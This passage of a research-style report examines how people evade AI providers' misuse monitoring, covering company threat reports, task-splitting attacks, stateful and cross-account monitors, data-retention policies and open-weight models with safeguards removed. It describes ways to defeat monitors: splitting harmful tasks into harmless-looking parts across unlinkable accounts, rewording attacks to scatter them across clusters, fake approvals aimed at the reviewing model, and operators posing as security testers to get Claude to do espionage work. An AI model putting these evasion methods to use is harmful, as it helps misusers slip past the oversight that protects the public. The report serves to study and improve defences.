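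Anthropic has since made Claude's reasoning harder to extract. It can also require users to verify their identity if they show signs of reselling access or connecting from an unsupported country. Accounts that don't pass the check lose access.

Many of the people whose conversations reached Claude weren't trying to avoid monitoring. Anthropic reports that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly forwarded some of their customers' requests to Claude, and that those customers thought they were using those companies' models. Some unknowingly exposed passwords and confidential company documents to Anthropic.

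Anthropic competes with the labs it accuses, and outsiders can't inspect its account records. OpenAI has complained about distillation since early 2025, and Google published a tracker of such attempts in 2026. Their reports make it more believable that distillation is widespread, but don't confirm Anthropic's figures or its claims about particular labs.

### Hiding malware from antivirus software

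Some of the evasion in these reports has nothing to do with AI monitoring. The malware developer's single-use ChatGPT accounts made the developer harder for OpenAI to track, but the developer also changed the malware's code to try to hide it from antivirus software on victims' computers.

A Russian espionage group in Anthropic's report used AI agents to check whether security products recognised its malware and, if so, to rewrite it until it went undetected. This doesn't show that the group could hide its use of Claude. Asking an AI model to disguise malware may even make a user easier for the AI company to catch.

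The dating apps' developers built them to behave differently while Apple's and Google's app stores were reviewing them. This is evidence of the studio's intentions, but not of how well it hid from Anthropic.

### Who is missing from these reports

Nearly everyone in these reports got caught, and careless people are easier to catch, so the reports overrepresent them. Suppose a company catches 10% of 50 careful operators and 80% of 50 careless ones. It will then have five careful operators and 40 careless ones to report on, so about 89% of its cases will involve careless people, although they are only half of all operators.

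We can't conclude from the Iranian operators who named their employers that people who evade monitoring usually give themselves away, because those who haven't been caught may be much better at hiding. The second account in the Tumbler Ridge case is unusual because a police announcement brought it to light, not OpenAI's monitoring. It shows that OpenAI misses some returning users, but we can't tell from one case how many.

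The companies also choose which cases to publish. They are probably less likely to report a scam network that removes dashes from its text if they have already reported similar cases. They may also prefer cases that make their investigators look good, and leave out details that would help others avoid detection. OpenAI wrote in October 2025 that it was increasingly finding operators who used several AI models. More operators may have been doing this, or investigators may have become better at spotting it.

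None of the reports gives the total number of people who try to evade monitoring. Anthropic came closest to a systematic count when it searched 30 days of activity associated with institutions in hostile states. It found roughly 35 research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science, though some could also have had dangerous uses. Anthropic also linked nine accounts to a Russian group developing software for attack drones, but eight were used only for ordinary freelance work. Getting round a regional block is therefore weak evidence that someone is doing anything else wrong.

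Much of the information about what operators achieved comes from the operators themselves. They have a reason to exaggerate when writing status reports for a boss, and OpenAI warns that it often can't verify such claims. Outside evidence can support parts of an account. For example, Microsoft published a report in July 2026 on a method the Russian espionage group had used to attack people through hotel Wi-Fi. This supports Anthropic's account of the attack, though not necessarily its account of what Claude did.

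These problems matter less for claims about what is possible, because one well-documented case is enough. Some operators disguise AI text, rotate accounts, take refused work elsewhere and return after bans, so a ban or a refusal doesn't always end an operation. But we can't tell from the reports how common any of these tactics is, whether they are becoming more common or which ones work best.

A company could learn more by hiring testers to imitate known operators without telling its investigators which accounts the testers were using. If the investigators caught 30 of 100 test operations, their recall for that kind of behaviour would be about 30%. The company would still learn little about tactics that nobody there had thought of.

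## Can a monitor see a harmful task that has been split into harmless-looking parts?

Many of the operators that AI companies caught revealed what they were doing within a single conversation. Others use task splitting, dividing a forbidden task into parts that each look harmless. A monitor that scores one conversation at a time has very little to find in such cases.

*Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) describes a simple example, in which people using false identities to get remote jobs asked an AI model for cover letters and answers to interview questions. A cover letter for an invented applicant looks like any other. A monitor that blocks these requests also blocks honest job seekers, and a better classifier won't help because the requests are the same.

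The monitor might detect one account asking for letters under thirty different names, but only if it kept a record of the earlier requests. A stateful monitor keeps such a record and combines evidence across messages, sessions or accounts.

People also split a task into separate questions without meaning to evade monitoring. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues mention the man who blew up a vehicle outside a Las Vegas hotel in January 2025. He had asked ChatGPT several separate questions, including whether fireworks were legal in Arizona. He may just have asked each question as it occurred to him, as most people do.

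### An espionage campaign made of small tasks

In September 2025 Anthropic detected a group using Claude Code, the company's coding tool, to attack about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. The group, which Anthropic believes was sponsored by the Chinese state, broke into a handful of them. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) explains that the operators gave Claude small technical tasks that each looked legitimate, and claimed to work for a cybersecurity firm that was testing defences. The operators' own software kept track of the overall plan and combined the results.

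Claude did 80% to 90% of the hands-on work. At the peak it made thousands of requests, often several a second. Anthropic says it eventually detected the attack because the activity was sustained. The company then spent ten days working out the extent of the campaign and banned accounts as it found them.

Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, say that Anthropic identified the misuse by piecing together evidence from separate sessions. Anthropic's own report is less specific and omits how many accounts the group used and what linked them. The volume and speed of the requests probably helped Anthropic detect the group, so a more patient group might have been harder to catch.

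### Learning something forbidden from permitted answers

Tests of AI safeguards have mostly checked whether a model gives a forbidden answer. Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Breach by a Thousand Leaks*, argue that such tests overlook "inferential adversaries", who work out what they want to know from answers that are each allowed. They distinguish these users from "security adversaries", who try to force the model to produce a forbidden output, for example with a jailbreak (a prompt designed to get past its safeguards).

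Their test measures how much the attacker learns. If the attacker gives the correct answer a probability of *p* before questioning the model and *p*′ afterwards, the leak is

*p*′ · log(*p*′ / *p*).

The logarithm alone would treat a rise from 10% to 90% the same as a rise from 0.1% to 0.9%, because both are ninefold. Multiplying by *p*′ makes the first leak count 100 times as much as the second, which would still leave the attacker almost certainly wrong.

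Glukhov and colleagues used 744 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity that safety filters had flagged. An attacking model got more information from related, innocent-looking questions than from a common jailbreak method, and it set off the filters less often. AI agents, which carry out tasks as well as answering questions, have a similar weakness. In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, a test of such agents unrelated to the TikTok study of the same name, they refused harmful tasks much less often when the tasks came in parts.

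Glukhov and colleagues also prove that any defence that guarantees a limit on such leaks makes the model less useful, because it has to withhold facts from everyone, including the honest people they would help.

### A benchmark for monitors with memory

To test a monitor against task splitting, researchers need tasks that the attacker can't do without the monitored model. Many older tests don't meet this condition because weak models that anyone can download already do well on them. Others contain questions that safe models will answer. Two versions of Claude answered more than 99.9% of the questions in one leading set.

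Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues therefore created Benchmarks for Stateful Defenses. They had an AI model rewrite existing multiple-choice questions to make them more harmful, then kept a question only if it met three conditions:

- Several strong models that were willing to answer agreed on the answer.
- A safety-trained Claude model refused to answer.
- Weak models got it wrong in at least four of five attempts.

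About 1% of the biology questions survived, which left 50. The researchers made another 15 on cybersecurity in the same way. Models can agree on a wrong answer, so a few of the "correct" answers may be wrong.

The benchmark measures misuse uplift, the share of tasks an attacker completes with the strong model's help minus the share a weak model completes alone. The weak model did little better than guessing, which would get 25% of four-option questions right. GPT-5 got 1.3% of the biology questions right when asked directly, because it refused most of them. When the weak model split the questions and combined GPT-5's answers, it got 50.6% right, an uplift of roughly 25 percentage points. The best jailbreak reached 18.7%.

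The uplift was smaller for attackers who already had a strong model. Qwen3-235B, a large model that anyone can download, answered 73% of the questions correctly both alone and with GPT-5's help. Even a perfect monitor at OpenAI would have made no difference on these questions to someone with that model.

The benchmark also tests whether a monitor can tell parts of a harmful task from innocent questions. Llama Guard 3, a widely used safety classifier, scored the harmful part higher only 60% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Training it on examples of the same attack raised this to 76%.

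Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues then tried judging users by their history. A monitor that read each user's most recent requests worked well until the attacker mixed in many harmless ones, which pushed the harmful requests out of its memory. A better monitor kept up to 30 of each user's most suspicious requests, however old they were, and used a language model to judge them together. With a larger model as the judge, the score rose from 71% when judging single requests to 86% when judging users.

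Padding still caused many false alarms. With the threshold set to reach a recall of 90%, only 13% to 19% of this monitor's flags were correct, depending on the amount of padding. A monitor that judged each request separately did far worse, with its share of correct flags falling from 16% with light padding to almost zero with heavy padding.

### Remembering one conversation

*Monitoring Decomposition Attacks with Lightweight Sequential Monitors*, presented at the ICLR 2026 conference, reaches a much more optimistic conclusion. Its monitor rereads the conversation as each new request arrives and judges the requests together. The researchers assembled 4,634 tasks, covering questions, image generation and work for AI agents, each with a version split into harmless-looking parts. The split versions succeeded against GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, 87% of the time on average.

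A small model with carefully written instructions defended successfully in 93% of cases, outperforming larger or more specialised monitors while cutting costs by 90% and delays by 50%. It also held up when attackers added many unrelated tasks or used software to search for weaknesses. The researchers call this kind of defence "surprisingly easy".

The 93% is a success rate against attacks, so it doesn't show how often the monitor would stop innocent users. The monitor also can't combine the parts if someone starts a new conversation for each one. A monitor that tracks a single account has the same problem if the person changes accounts.

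### How a monitor can read across accounts

The monitor designed by Brown, Bhargav and colleagues compares conversations from all users while they are still using the service. It handles each new request in five steps:

1. A small language model scores the request and the conversation so far for suspiciousness, from 0 to 1. A standard monitor would stop here.
2. Another model turns the conversation into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Conversations about similar things get similar lists.
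3. The monitor compares this list with the centre of each cluster, a group of similar conversations from any number of users. It adds the conversation to the closest cluster and updates the centre, or starts a new cluster if none is close enough.
4. The cluster stores its most suspicious conversations, without duplicates, and the monitor adds up the highest scores.
5. If the total is high enough, or if the new request is fairly suspicious on its own, a more thorough check follows. A language model reads the request alongside the most suspicious conversations in the cluster and decides whether to allow it.

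Suppose a service refuses any request that scores at least 0.8, and reviews a cluster when its five highest scores add up to at least 2. Five accounts each send one request that scores 0.45. A standard monitor would let all five through, but together they score 2.25, which triggers a review. The researchers instruct the reviewing model to treat suspicious steps in several sessions as stronger evidence than repetition within one session.

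Cluster centres make this affordable. Let *N* be the number of stored conversations, *M* the number of clusters and *d* the length of each list of numbers. Comparing a new request with every stored conversation takes about *dN* steps, and regrouping all the conversations from scratch takes about *dN*². Comparing it with the centres and ranking them takes about

*dM* + *M* log *M*.

Suppose a service has stored a million conversations in 2,000 clusters, and represents each conversation and each cluster's centre as a list of 1,000 numbers. Comparing a new request with every conversation would take a billion multiplications, while comparing it with only the centres would take two million. Regrouping all the conversations would take about a million billion, and the service would have to do it again for the next request.

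The final review takes a lot of computation, but few requests need it. In the researchers' tests, the monitor added almost no delay for about 99% of traffic.

### How much the extra memory helped

Brown, Bhargav and colleagues first built an attack to test the monitor on. One AI model divided difficult hacking exercises among copies of a stronger model, each of which saw only its own small part. A standard monitor almost always caught a task split within one conversation, but it caught the version spread across accounts only about 20% of the time. When it did catch that version, the attack had often already gone through most of its stages.

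The researchers then hid 50 such attacks among innocent conversations taken from records of coding agents and web assistants, with either 10 or 100 innocent conversations for each harmful one. At the higher ratio, they mixed 272 harmful conversations with 27,200 innocent ones. An attack counted as caught if the monitor refused any of its harmful requests, which may be why the standard monitor did better here than in the first test.

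| Innocent conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Attacks caught | Innocent conversations with a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Standard | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 10 | Stateful | 81.1% to 87.2% | 2.35% to 3.09% |
| 100 | Standard | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Stateful | 65.8% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Standard | 85.0% | 9.01% |
| 100 | Stateful | 85.0% | 4.30% |

At the higher ratio, the stateful monitor also cut the paper's measure of detection time by about 30%, from 37.2 harmful steps to 25.4. The researchers counted all the steps of a missed attack, so some of the improvement may come from catching more attacks rather than catching each one sooner.

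These are real gains, but the false positive rates would be hard to accept. A rate of 1.47% means refusals in about 400 of the 27,200 innocent conversations. On a real service, attacks would be far rarer than one conversation in 100, so nearly all refusals would affect innocent people. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues also found that the stateful monitor's advantage narrows as innocent traffic grows. They suggest companies filter their traffic first so that the monitor has less to search.

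### Two months of attempts to beat it

Six testers then spent two months attacking successive versions of the monitor, making more than 100,000 attempts under 1,159 user names. They could see the suspiciousness scores and which cluster each request was in, so they knew much more than real attackers would.

The testers found two main weaknesses. Changes in wording could scatter an attack over several neighbouring clusters, so that no single cluster looked suspicious enough for a review. The researchers responded by comparing each request with a group of related clusters. The other weakness was that ambiguous conversations stayed in a cluster's memory too long and caused false alarms. The final version removes duplicates and shows the reviewing model only the most suspicious conversations.

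The monitor caught all 29 sessions in which testers split a task within one conversation, but with so few sessions, its true recall on such tasks could still be as low as about 90%. It also caught 528 of 644 sessions (82%) in which testers tried to mislead the reviewing model with fake approvals.

The monitor also helped against ordinary jailbreaks, which surprised the researchers. Testers developing a jailbreak tried many versions of it, often under different user names. The similar attempts ended up in the same clusters, so changing accounts didn't completely separate new attempts from earlier ones. But Brown, Bhargav and colleagues acknowledge that someone who works very hard to disguise a task can still complete part of it.

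### When nothing links the accounts

Other researchers have tried to do without account information. Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TwinGate*, trained a model to give similar embeddings to requests that serve the same harmful goal, even when their topics have little in common. This could also group innocent people by mistake, so a second, unmodified model checks whether the requests really are similar. TwinGate detected more than 76% of harmful goals and wrongly flagged fewer than 0.2% of innocent requests. On a service with 10 million innocent requests a day, that rate could still mean nearly 20,000 false flags.

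Four months later, two of the same researchers published a much more pessimistic result with new colleagues. In *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) consider an attacker who uses accounts the company can't link and combines the answers elsewhere. They assume that innocent people also ask for each part.

Suppose a harmful task has three parts, which 10, 40 and 200 innocent people also request. The attacker needs all three, so the monitor can stop the task most cheaply by blocking the first part for everyone, at a cost of 10 innocent requests. If it can afford to block only five on average, the best it can do is block that part half the time, and the attacker succeeds the other half. In general, if *D* is the number of innocent requests the monitor must block to stop every attack, and *B* is the number it can afford to block, the attacker's lowest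 possible chance of success is

1 − *B*/*D*,

or zero if *B* is larger than *D*. This holds if the attacker gets one try at each part and the monitor can't tell the attacker's requests from the innocent ones.

The monitor can do better if innocent requests come from familiar accounts, because it can then be stricter with new ones. In the most favourable case that Sun, Zhao and colleagues studied, the monitor stopped every attack and refused only about 0.8% of innocent requests for the same things. But when attackers could try again after a refusal, their chance of success rose to 37% with two attempts and 92% with sixteen.

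The researchers also tested real monitors on 91 programming tasks and 11,393 innocent requests for the same pieces of code. They allowed each monitor to refuse at most 1% of those requests and 0.5% of ordinary traffic. In the main test, the best monitor within these limits stopped about 2% of attacks. TwinGate and a monitor modelled on the one by Brown, Bhargav and colleagues stopped none.

Most of the monitors could tell requests for the relevant code from ordinary traffic very well. Their main problem was that they couldn't tell which requests for that code came from an attacker. To stop every attack, even a monitor with perfect information about what each request provided had to refuse 22% of the innocent requests for the same code. If it had also had information about who would combine the answers, it could have stopped every attack without refusing any innocent requests.

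This helps explain why Brown, Bhargav and colleagues got better results. Their innocent traffic was mostly ordinary coding and web tasks, so a monitor could do well partly by detecting that a group of requests involved hacking. In the later test, innocent users wanted exactly the same things as the attackers, and the limits on false positives were stricter. The adapted monitor also saw only users' requests, while the original could see the agents' actions too.

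Neither test shows how well these monitors would do on a real service. Sun, Zhao and colleagues built their innocent requests artificially and don't know how often real users ask for the same things as attackers. New accounts may also cost money or leave traces that link them, like the fixed request format of the 29 Claude accounts in Bangladesh.

A harmful task is even harder to spot when its parts are split between several companies' models. Anthropic notes that it could see only the spies' use of Claude. If they had sent half of their tasks to another company's model, each company would have seen only half of the pattern.

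### The cost to other users

A monitor that works across accounts has to keep many people's conversations and compare them. In the design by Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, the reviewing model reads excerpts from other users' conversations whenever a request triggers a review. Someone who has done nothing wrong could therefore have excerpts from a private conversation read because a stranger asked about something similar.

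If 1% of requests triggered a review, a service with 100 million requests a day would carry out a million reviews a day, each of which could involve several people's conversations. The real share could be lower, because the test traffic contained far more attacks than normal traffic would. A company could also expose less of what users wrote by having software summarise groups of conversations, as Anthropic's analysis tool Clio does, but a summary may leave out the detail that links two parts of an attack.

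A monitor that follows each account separately avoids mixing people's conversations. But it works only if people can't easily change accounts, so the company may have to ask for identity documents or verified payment details. Sun, Zhao and colleagues note that strong identity checks reduce privacy and access. Someone without the right documents could lose the service, and someone with a sensitive question might not want to ask it under their real name.

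Innocent people working on similar tasks could be mistaken for a single attacker. If 200 students on a cybersecurity course all ask an AI model for help with the same exercise, each request looks slightly suspicious, and together they could look like one attack spread over 200 accounts. In their tests, Brown, Bhargav and colleagues treated as forbidden exercises from the kind of hacking competition that students enter to practise. They say this was only a rule for the test, not a claim that companies should refuse such exercises, and they warned the reviewing model that the rule can block legitimate security work.

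A student whose request the monitor blocks may also find it hard to appeal, because the evidence against her includes other people's conversations. The company can't show her those conversations without violating the other users' privacy, and she can't explain why 199 strangers asked questions similar to hers.

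## Do people move to temporary, private or unmonitored AI tools?

A monitor that combines evidence from several conversations needs a record of them. Some tools keep that record only briefly, and a model running on the user's own computer never sends one to an AI company. These options differ in who they prevent from seeing the conversations.

| Option | Who can no longer see the activity | Who may still see it |
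|---|---|---|
| Temporary chat | People who share the account | The AI provider, for a limited time |
| Zero-retention contract | The AI provider, once it has answered | The customer's own staff |
| Disappearing post | Viewers who arrive too late | The platform, and anyone who saved a copy |
| Closed group | Outsiders, including researchers | Members, and the platform unless it encrypts messages end to end |
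| Unapproved tool at work | The employer | The tool's provider |
| Model on one's own computer | AI providers | Anyone with access to the computer |

Many people choose these options for reasons other than avoiding monitoring. A lawyer may need a zero-retention contract to protect her clients, and someone else may run a model at home because it works without an internet connection.

### How long providers keep temporary chats

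OpenAI can keep a temporary ChatGPT conversation for about as long as it keeps an ordinary one after the user deletes it. OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT* says that OpenAI schedules deleted chats for permanent removal within 30 days. The two may therefore differ little for OpenAI's safety systems.

During a temporary chat, OpenAI may still draw on the user's earlier conversations for limited safety purposes, even if the user has turned personalisation off. If the user's custom version of ChatGPT sends data to another company, that company may keep the data for longer than 30 days.

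Google keeps temporary Gemini chats for 72 hours, according to its *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*. It doesn't train its models on them, but it uses them to protect itself, its users and the public, sometimes with the help of human reviewers. Google keeps reviewed chats for up to three years, which would apparently include temporary chats reviewed for safety.

Anthropic calls its version an incognito chat. It deletes business customers' incognito chats within 30 days unless its systems flag a violation of its rules. It can keep flagged chats for up to two years and their safety scores for up to seven, so the chats that monitoring is meant to catch can be kept the longest.

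Keeping chats for a shorter time is better for privacy but leaves less history for a monitor that compares requests over time. After 72 hours, Google may no longer have an earlier request to compare with a new one, unless someone reviewed or flagged the earlier one.

Courts can also override these retention periods. In 2025, a court in a case involving the New York Times ordered OpenAI to preserve chats that it would normally have deleted, including temporary ones. Users who had deleted a conversation could not make OpenAI erase it.

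### Zero-retention contracts

Some businesses have contracts under which the AI provider doesn't store their prompts or the answers. The provider can still check each request as it arrives, but it can't look back over past requests for patterns.

In June 2026, Anthropic stopped offering its most capable models without data retention. *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that the company would keep prompts and outputs for 30 days because some attacks show up only across many requests. Staff couldn't read them by default, but a small group of approved reviewers could in cases such as an automated flag, and Anthropic would log each access.

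Many customers, especially in regulated industries, struggled to use the models on those terms. In September, after consulting more than 100 of them, Anthropic announced a replacement in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*. Customers can store the records in their own cloud accounts, where Anthropic's software scans them for signs of serious misuse across time and accounts. The software sends any flags to the customer, and no Anthropic employee has to read the conversations. The Stack's *Anthropic's new Mythos and Fable models* reports that OpenAI had introduced a similar policy a month earlier.

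This should work well against a thief who has stolen an employee's password, because the employer also wants to catch the thief. It is less useful if the people running the company are responsible for the misuse, since they would receive the flags about themselves. Anthropic limits the scheme to eligible organisations, which presumably reduces that risk.

Anthropic also promised eligible customers zero retention on two of its strongest models until the new system was ready, even though it had said it needed the stored records. It may have judged these customers unlikely to misuse the models, or worried that they would move to a competitor.

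### Disappearing posts and closed groups

Viewers can usually see a disappearing post for only a day or so, but the platform can still check it when the user uploads it. Disappearing posts cause more trouble for researchers, because an audit of deepfakes like the one by Rijsbosch and colleagues can include only posts that are still up when someone collects them.

Closed groups are even harder to study. If the service encrypts messages end to end, it can't read them on its own servers, and outsiders may learn of a harmful picture only when a member reports it. This matters a great deal for sexual deepfakes (fake sexual images of real people), because they can do harm without a large audience. A group of 20 classmates may include everyone whose opinion the victim cares about.

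A researcher who gets into such a group can count its members and the images they post. Those counts don't show how many similar groups the researcher couldn't enter or never found, or how many members saved the images and passed them on. Adding up the members of several groups can count one person many times, and some members never post or request anything.

Even an accurate count wouldn't show why people were in the group. To show displacement, a researcher would need to know that members had previously made or shared such images somewhere with stricter checks. Some may instead have started in the group because a friend invited them.

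Software counts have a similar problem because they don't show how many people use the software. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) examined applications built on downloadable language models with their safeguards removed. It found 110 that mentioned the messaging service Telegram, where such models run as chatbots for general conversation, sexual role-play and cybersecurity. This shows that developers have brought these models to a messaging app. The report covers language models, so it provides little evidence about deepfake images.

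### Hidden AI use at work

The largest survey of hidden AI use at work is the University of Melbourne and KPMG's *Trust, attitudes and use of AI* (2025). It ran from November 2024 to January 2025 and covered over 48,000 people in 47 countries, including more than 32,000 workers. Its best-known result is that 57% of employees had used AI in "non-transparent ways".

That figure combines two questions: whether people present AI content as their own, and whether they avoid revealing that they use AI. The university's announcement, *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge*, says 57% of employees hide their AI use "and" present AI work as their own, which makes it sound as if they all did both.

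The survey asked how often people had done each thing, and the headline figures seem to include those who answered "rarely". The share who did so at least sometimes is 39% for one question and 42% for the other. Similarly, 48% had put company information into a public AI tool, but 14% had done so only rarely.

In the same survey, rule-breaking such as uploading sensitive information was most common among employees whose organisation banned generative AI.

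| Employer's policy on generative AI | Employees who reported such behaviour |
|---|---|
| Ban | 67% |
| Policy that guides its use | 56% |
| Employee doesn't know | 38% |
| No policy | 33% |

The University of Melbourne and KPMG suggest that outright bans may be ineffective, but their survey questions seem to have gone only to employees who use AI, and a ban changes who is in that group. Suppose a company has 100 employees. Without a policy, 80 of them use AI and 33% of those users upload something sensitive, or about 26 people. With a ban, only 20 use AI and 67% of them upload something sensitive, or about 13 people. In this example, the ban halves the number of people who upload sensitive information, even though the percentage of AI users who do so doubles.

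These user numbers are invented, and a real ban may deter far fewer people. Companies with more sensitive information may also be more likely to introduce a ban. Companies without a policy could look better because their employees have no policy to break.

There is some direct evidence that restrictions deter people from using AI. Among the 27% of employees who never intentionally used AI at work, 14% said one reason was that AI tools weren't approved or allowed. That is about 4% of all employees, while 6% of employees said their organisation had a ban.

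Much of the unapproved use may not be an attempt to hide anything. In the same survey, 56% had used AI at work without knowing whether it was allowed, and 70% of those who used AI at work used free public tools. These people may have picked the chatbot they already knew.

HRD's *Unsanctioned AI use outpaces employer guidance, data shows* describes a May 2026 poll of 1,020 employees, in which 76% had found their own AI tools and used them for work. But 52% said their employer provided no AI tools or only free public ones, so many of them probably had no approved tool to move away from.

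Lenovo, which sells computers to businesses, surveyed 6,000 employees of large organisations in 12 countries in December 2025 and January 2026. Up to a third used AI without oversight from their IT department, according to HRD's *Shadow AI rises as employees outpace workplace controls*. That is much lower than the 76% figure, but lack of oversight is a different measure, and large organisations may be more likely to supply approved tools.

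To measure how much monitoring moves workers to outside AI tools, an employer could start monitoring its approved chatbot in randomly chosen departments only. If use of the approved chatbot fell in those departments and anonymous surveys showed more use of outside tools there, the monitoring would be the likely cause. In Almog's experiment, freelancers used AI less when an employer could see their use of it, but the task gave them no second AI tool to switch to.

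### People who avoid lawful topics

Some people respond to monitoring by avoiding subjects they have a right to read or ask about. Legal scholars call this a chilling effect.

The best-known studies came after Edward Snowden, a former US intelligence contractor, leaked documents about internet surveillance by the US National Security Agency. Newspapers began publishing the documents in June 2013. Millions of people learned about the monitoring at roughly the same time, so researchers could compare behaviour before and after.

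Penney's *Chilling Effects* (2016) examined monthly views of Wikipedia articles on 48 topics related to terrorism, as Keller explains in *The Chilling Effect Is Real*. Views fell by nearly 30% after the disclosures, according to Citizen Lab's *Chilling Effects* (2016), a summary from the research group where Penney was a fellow. They fell further for topics that survey respondents had rated as especially sensitive.

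That second result supports Penney's explanation, since fear of surveillance should have the largest effect on the most sensitive topics. But interest in terrorism also follows the news. The Boston Marathon bombing took place in April 2013, so some of the traffic just before the disclosures may have been unusually high. Page views also can't show whether readers gave up on a subject or looked it up somewhere else.

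Keller also mentions a survey in which most Muslim Americans reported no change in their behaviour. Both findings may be right, because a minority of readers could account for a large fall in traffic, and people don't always notice that they have started to avoid something.

Marthews and Tucker (2014), in *Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior*, used Google Trends, a public index of how often people search for particular terms, to compare 282 terms across 11 countries before and after June 2013. Independent raters had scored each term for privacy in several ways, which let the researchers separate searches that might interest the government from those that would only embarrass someone in front of a friend. The index fell by roughly 10% for terms that seemed likely to cause trouble with the government.

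In *Catherine Tucker on Google Trends and NSA Surveillance*, a note published by Wittes (2014), Tucker wrote that there were many reasons to expect the disclosures to have no effect, including that people might not care much about them.

*Who's afraid of the NSA?* (2014), a post on the statistics blog StatsChat, called the claim that Americans had stopped searching for forbidden words "a wild exaggeration" of a small but definite change. It said this change had appeared in the US but not in other countries.

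Google Trends measures how popular a search is relative to other searches, not how many people made it. A 10% fall could mean that a tenth of people stopped, that everyone searched slightly less, or that some people switched to another search engine, which would be displacement.

Both studies concern monitoring by governments, which can arrest people. A chatbot provider can usually only close an account, so its monitoring may frighten people less. But people tell chatbots far more about themselves than they reveal in a search of a few words, which may make them more wary of being monitored.

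### Do chatbot users hold back?

Many people seem to tell chatbots a great deal even though they know a company runs them. In an interview study, *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes* (2026), almost all participants said they shared more when a chatbot seemed empathetic. One had talked at length about their father's death to a chatbot that remembered their earlier conversations.

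Most participants took no steps to protect their privacy in such conversations. A few used only text because they thought they were more likely to reveal something by accident when speaking. This was a small change, and it was as much a response to being drawn into saying too much as to the company storing the conversation. However, the study probably missed people who avoided chatbots altogether because of privacy worries.

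The court order on deleted chats provoked some anger. VentureBeat's *Sam Altman calls for AI privilege as OpenAI clarifies court order* quotes a complaint on X that drew more than a million views. It also quotes the software engineer Simon Willison, who thought that customers who pay to build on OpenAI's models might well switch to other providers. However, the view count doesn't show whether anyone changed what they typed into ChatGPT, and Willison was making a prediction.

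There seem to be no published studies of how users reacted when OpenAI decided, after the Tumbler Ridge shooting, to refer more cases to the police. The people most worth studying are those who have violent thoughts and want help with them. If they stop telling a chatbot because they fear the police, the company loses a warning sign and they may lose a chance to get help. But they may instead turn to a friend or doctor, which could be better for them.

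OpenAI could look for such an effect in its own data by comparing the share of conversations about sensitive but lawful subjects before and after the announcement, with ordinary subjects such as cooking as a control. Marthews and Tucker were able to make a similar comparison from outside Google because Google publishes an index of searches. Outside researchers have no comparable index of what people ask ChatGPT.

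### How good are models that anyone can download?

Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, which are the numbers that training produces. Someone who runs the model on their own computer needs no account, and the company that made the model doesn't see their conversations.

These models are a few months behind the best commercial ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the gap by finding when a publicly available commercial model first reached the score of the best downloadable model. On 3 December 2026, the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro led the downloadable models with a score of 337, which Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The gap was 64 days when Kimi's weights came out on 4 November, and it grows by a day every day until someone releases a better downloadable model.

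Other estimates of the lag vary with the date and the task. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives an average of four months for January to May 2026. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports a larger gap for cybersecurity. In August 2025, Epoch AI also estimated what a single gaming graphics card costing less than $2,500 could run.

| What is compared with the best commercial models | Lag |
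|---|---|
| Best downloadable model, December 2026 | 93 days |
| Best American downloadable model, December 2026 | 177 days |
| Best downloadable models, average from January to May 2026 | 4 months |
| Best downloadable model for cybersecurity, 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
| Models that fit on one gaming card, August 2025 | 6 to 12 months |

The real lag for models that run on a gaming card may be longer, because developers often tune small models to do well on particular tests. Raschka notes that AI companies may also have private models that reached these scores earlier, but that doesn't matter much to someone choosing where to take a forbidden task, since they can't use those models.

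The best downloadable models need far more memory than a gaming card has. Willison (2026) reports that Kimi K3, an earlier model in the same family, has 2.8 trillion parameters (individual weights). At half a byte each, a common level of compression, these would fill 1.4 terabytes of memory. A top gaming card has 32 gigabytes, so holding the model would take 44 cards, costing up to $110,000 in total.

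Most people who want to use such a model will therefore rent computers or use a company's website. A cloud company then has their payment details, and a website operator can read what they type. If Anthropic is right that Moonshot secretly forwarded some customers' requests to Claude, those customers had even less privacy.

A smaller model on a home computer takes much less money and skill to run, but it is less capable. It can still be more useful for misuse than a stronger commercial model that refuses harmful requests. In the biology test by Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, a downloadable model did far better on its own than GPT-5, which refused most of the questions when asked directly.

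### Has misuse moved to downloadable models?

Between January 2024 and March 2026, 10a Labs found 3,471 downloadable models whose safeguards someone had deliberately removed, and 8,164 compressed copies of these models that other people had made. Removing an original from a website does not remove its copies.

It also found 1,643 applications that used or recommended such models. Developers were adding about 30 a month in mid-2024 and 140 to 188 a month by late 2025. The researchers judged 25% of the applications explicitly malicious and the other 75% ambiguous, meaning people could use them for harmful or legitimate purposes. General-purpose chatbots were the largest group, at 37%.

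The number of applications is a poor guide to how many people use them. Together they had just over 11,600 stars, which users of the software-sharing site GitHub give to projects they like. That is an average of about seven each, so many of the applications probably have very few users. The tool for removing Claude's watermark got more stars within days than all of these applications combined.

Over 293 days, SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers* found 175,108 computers that were running downloadable AI models and that anyone could reach over the internet. At least 201 of them, about 0.1%, had standard instructions telling the model to ignore its safeguards. The true number could be much higher, because the researchers could see only the instructions that computers revealed, and an altered model may not need any.

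More than a third of these computers appeared only once in the scans. The most common model size was 8 to 14 billion parameters, at least 200 times smaller than Kimi K3, so few owners were running anything close to the best downloadable models.

The scans also missed the people most relevant to this question, those who run a model at home to avoid being noticed. The scans detect a computer only if its owner has left the AI software open to the internet, perhaps often by mistake, and people running a model privately have no need to do that.

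Neither count shows whether individual users moved from a monitored service to an unmonitored one. The clearest cases come from the companies' own investigations. In one, operators linked to Chinese law enforcement used ChatGPT and also ran Chinese models themselves.

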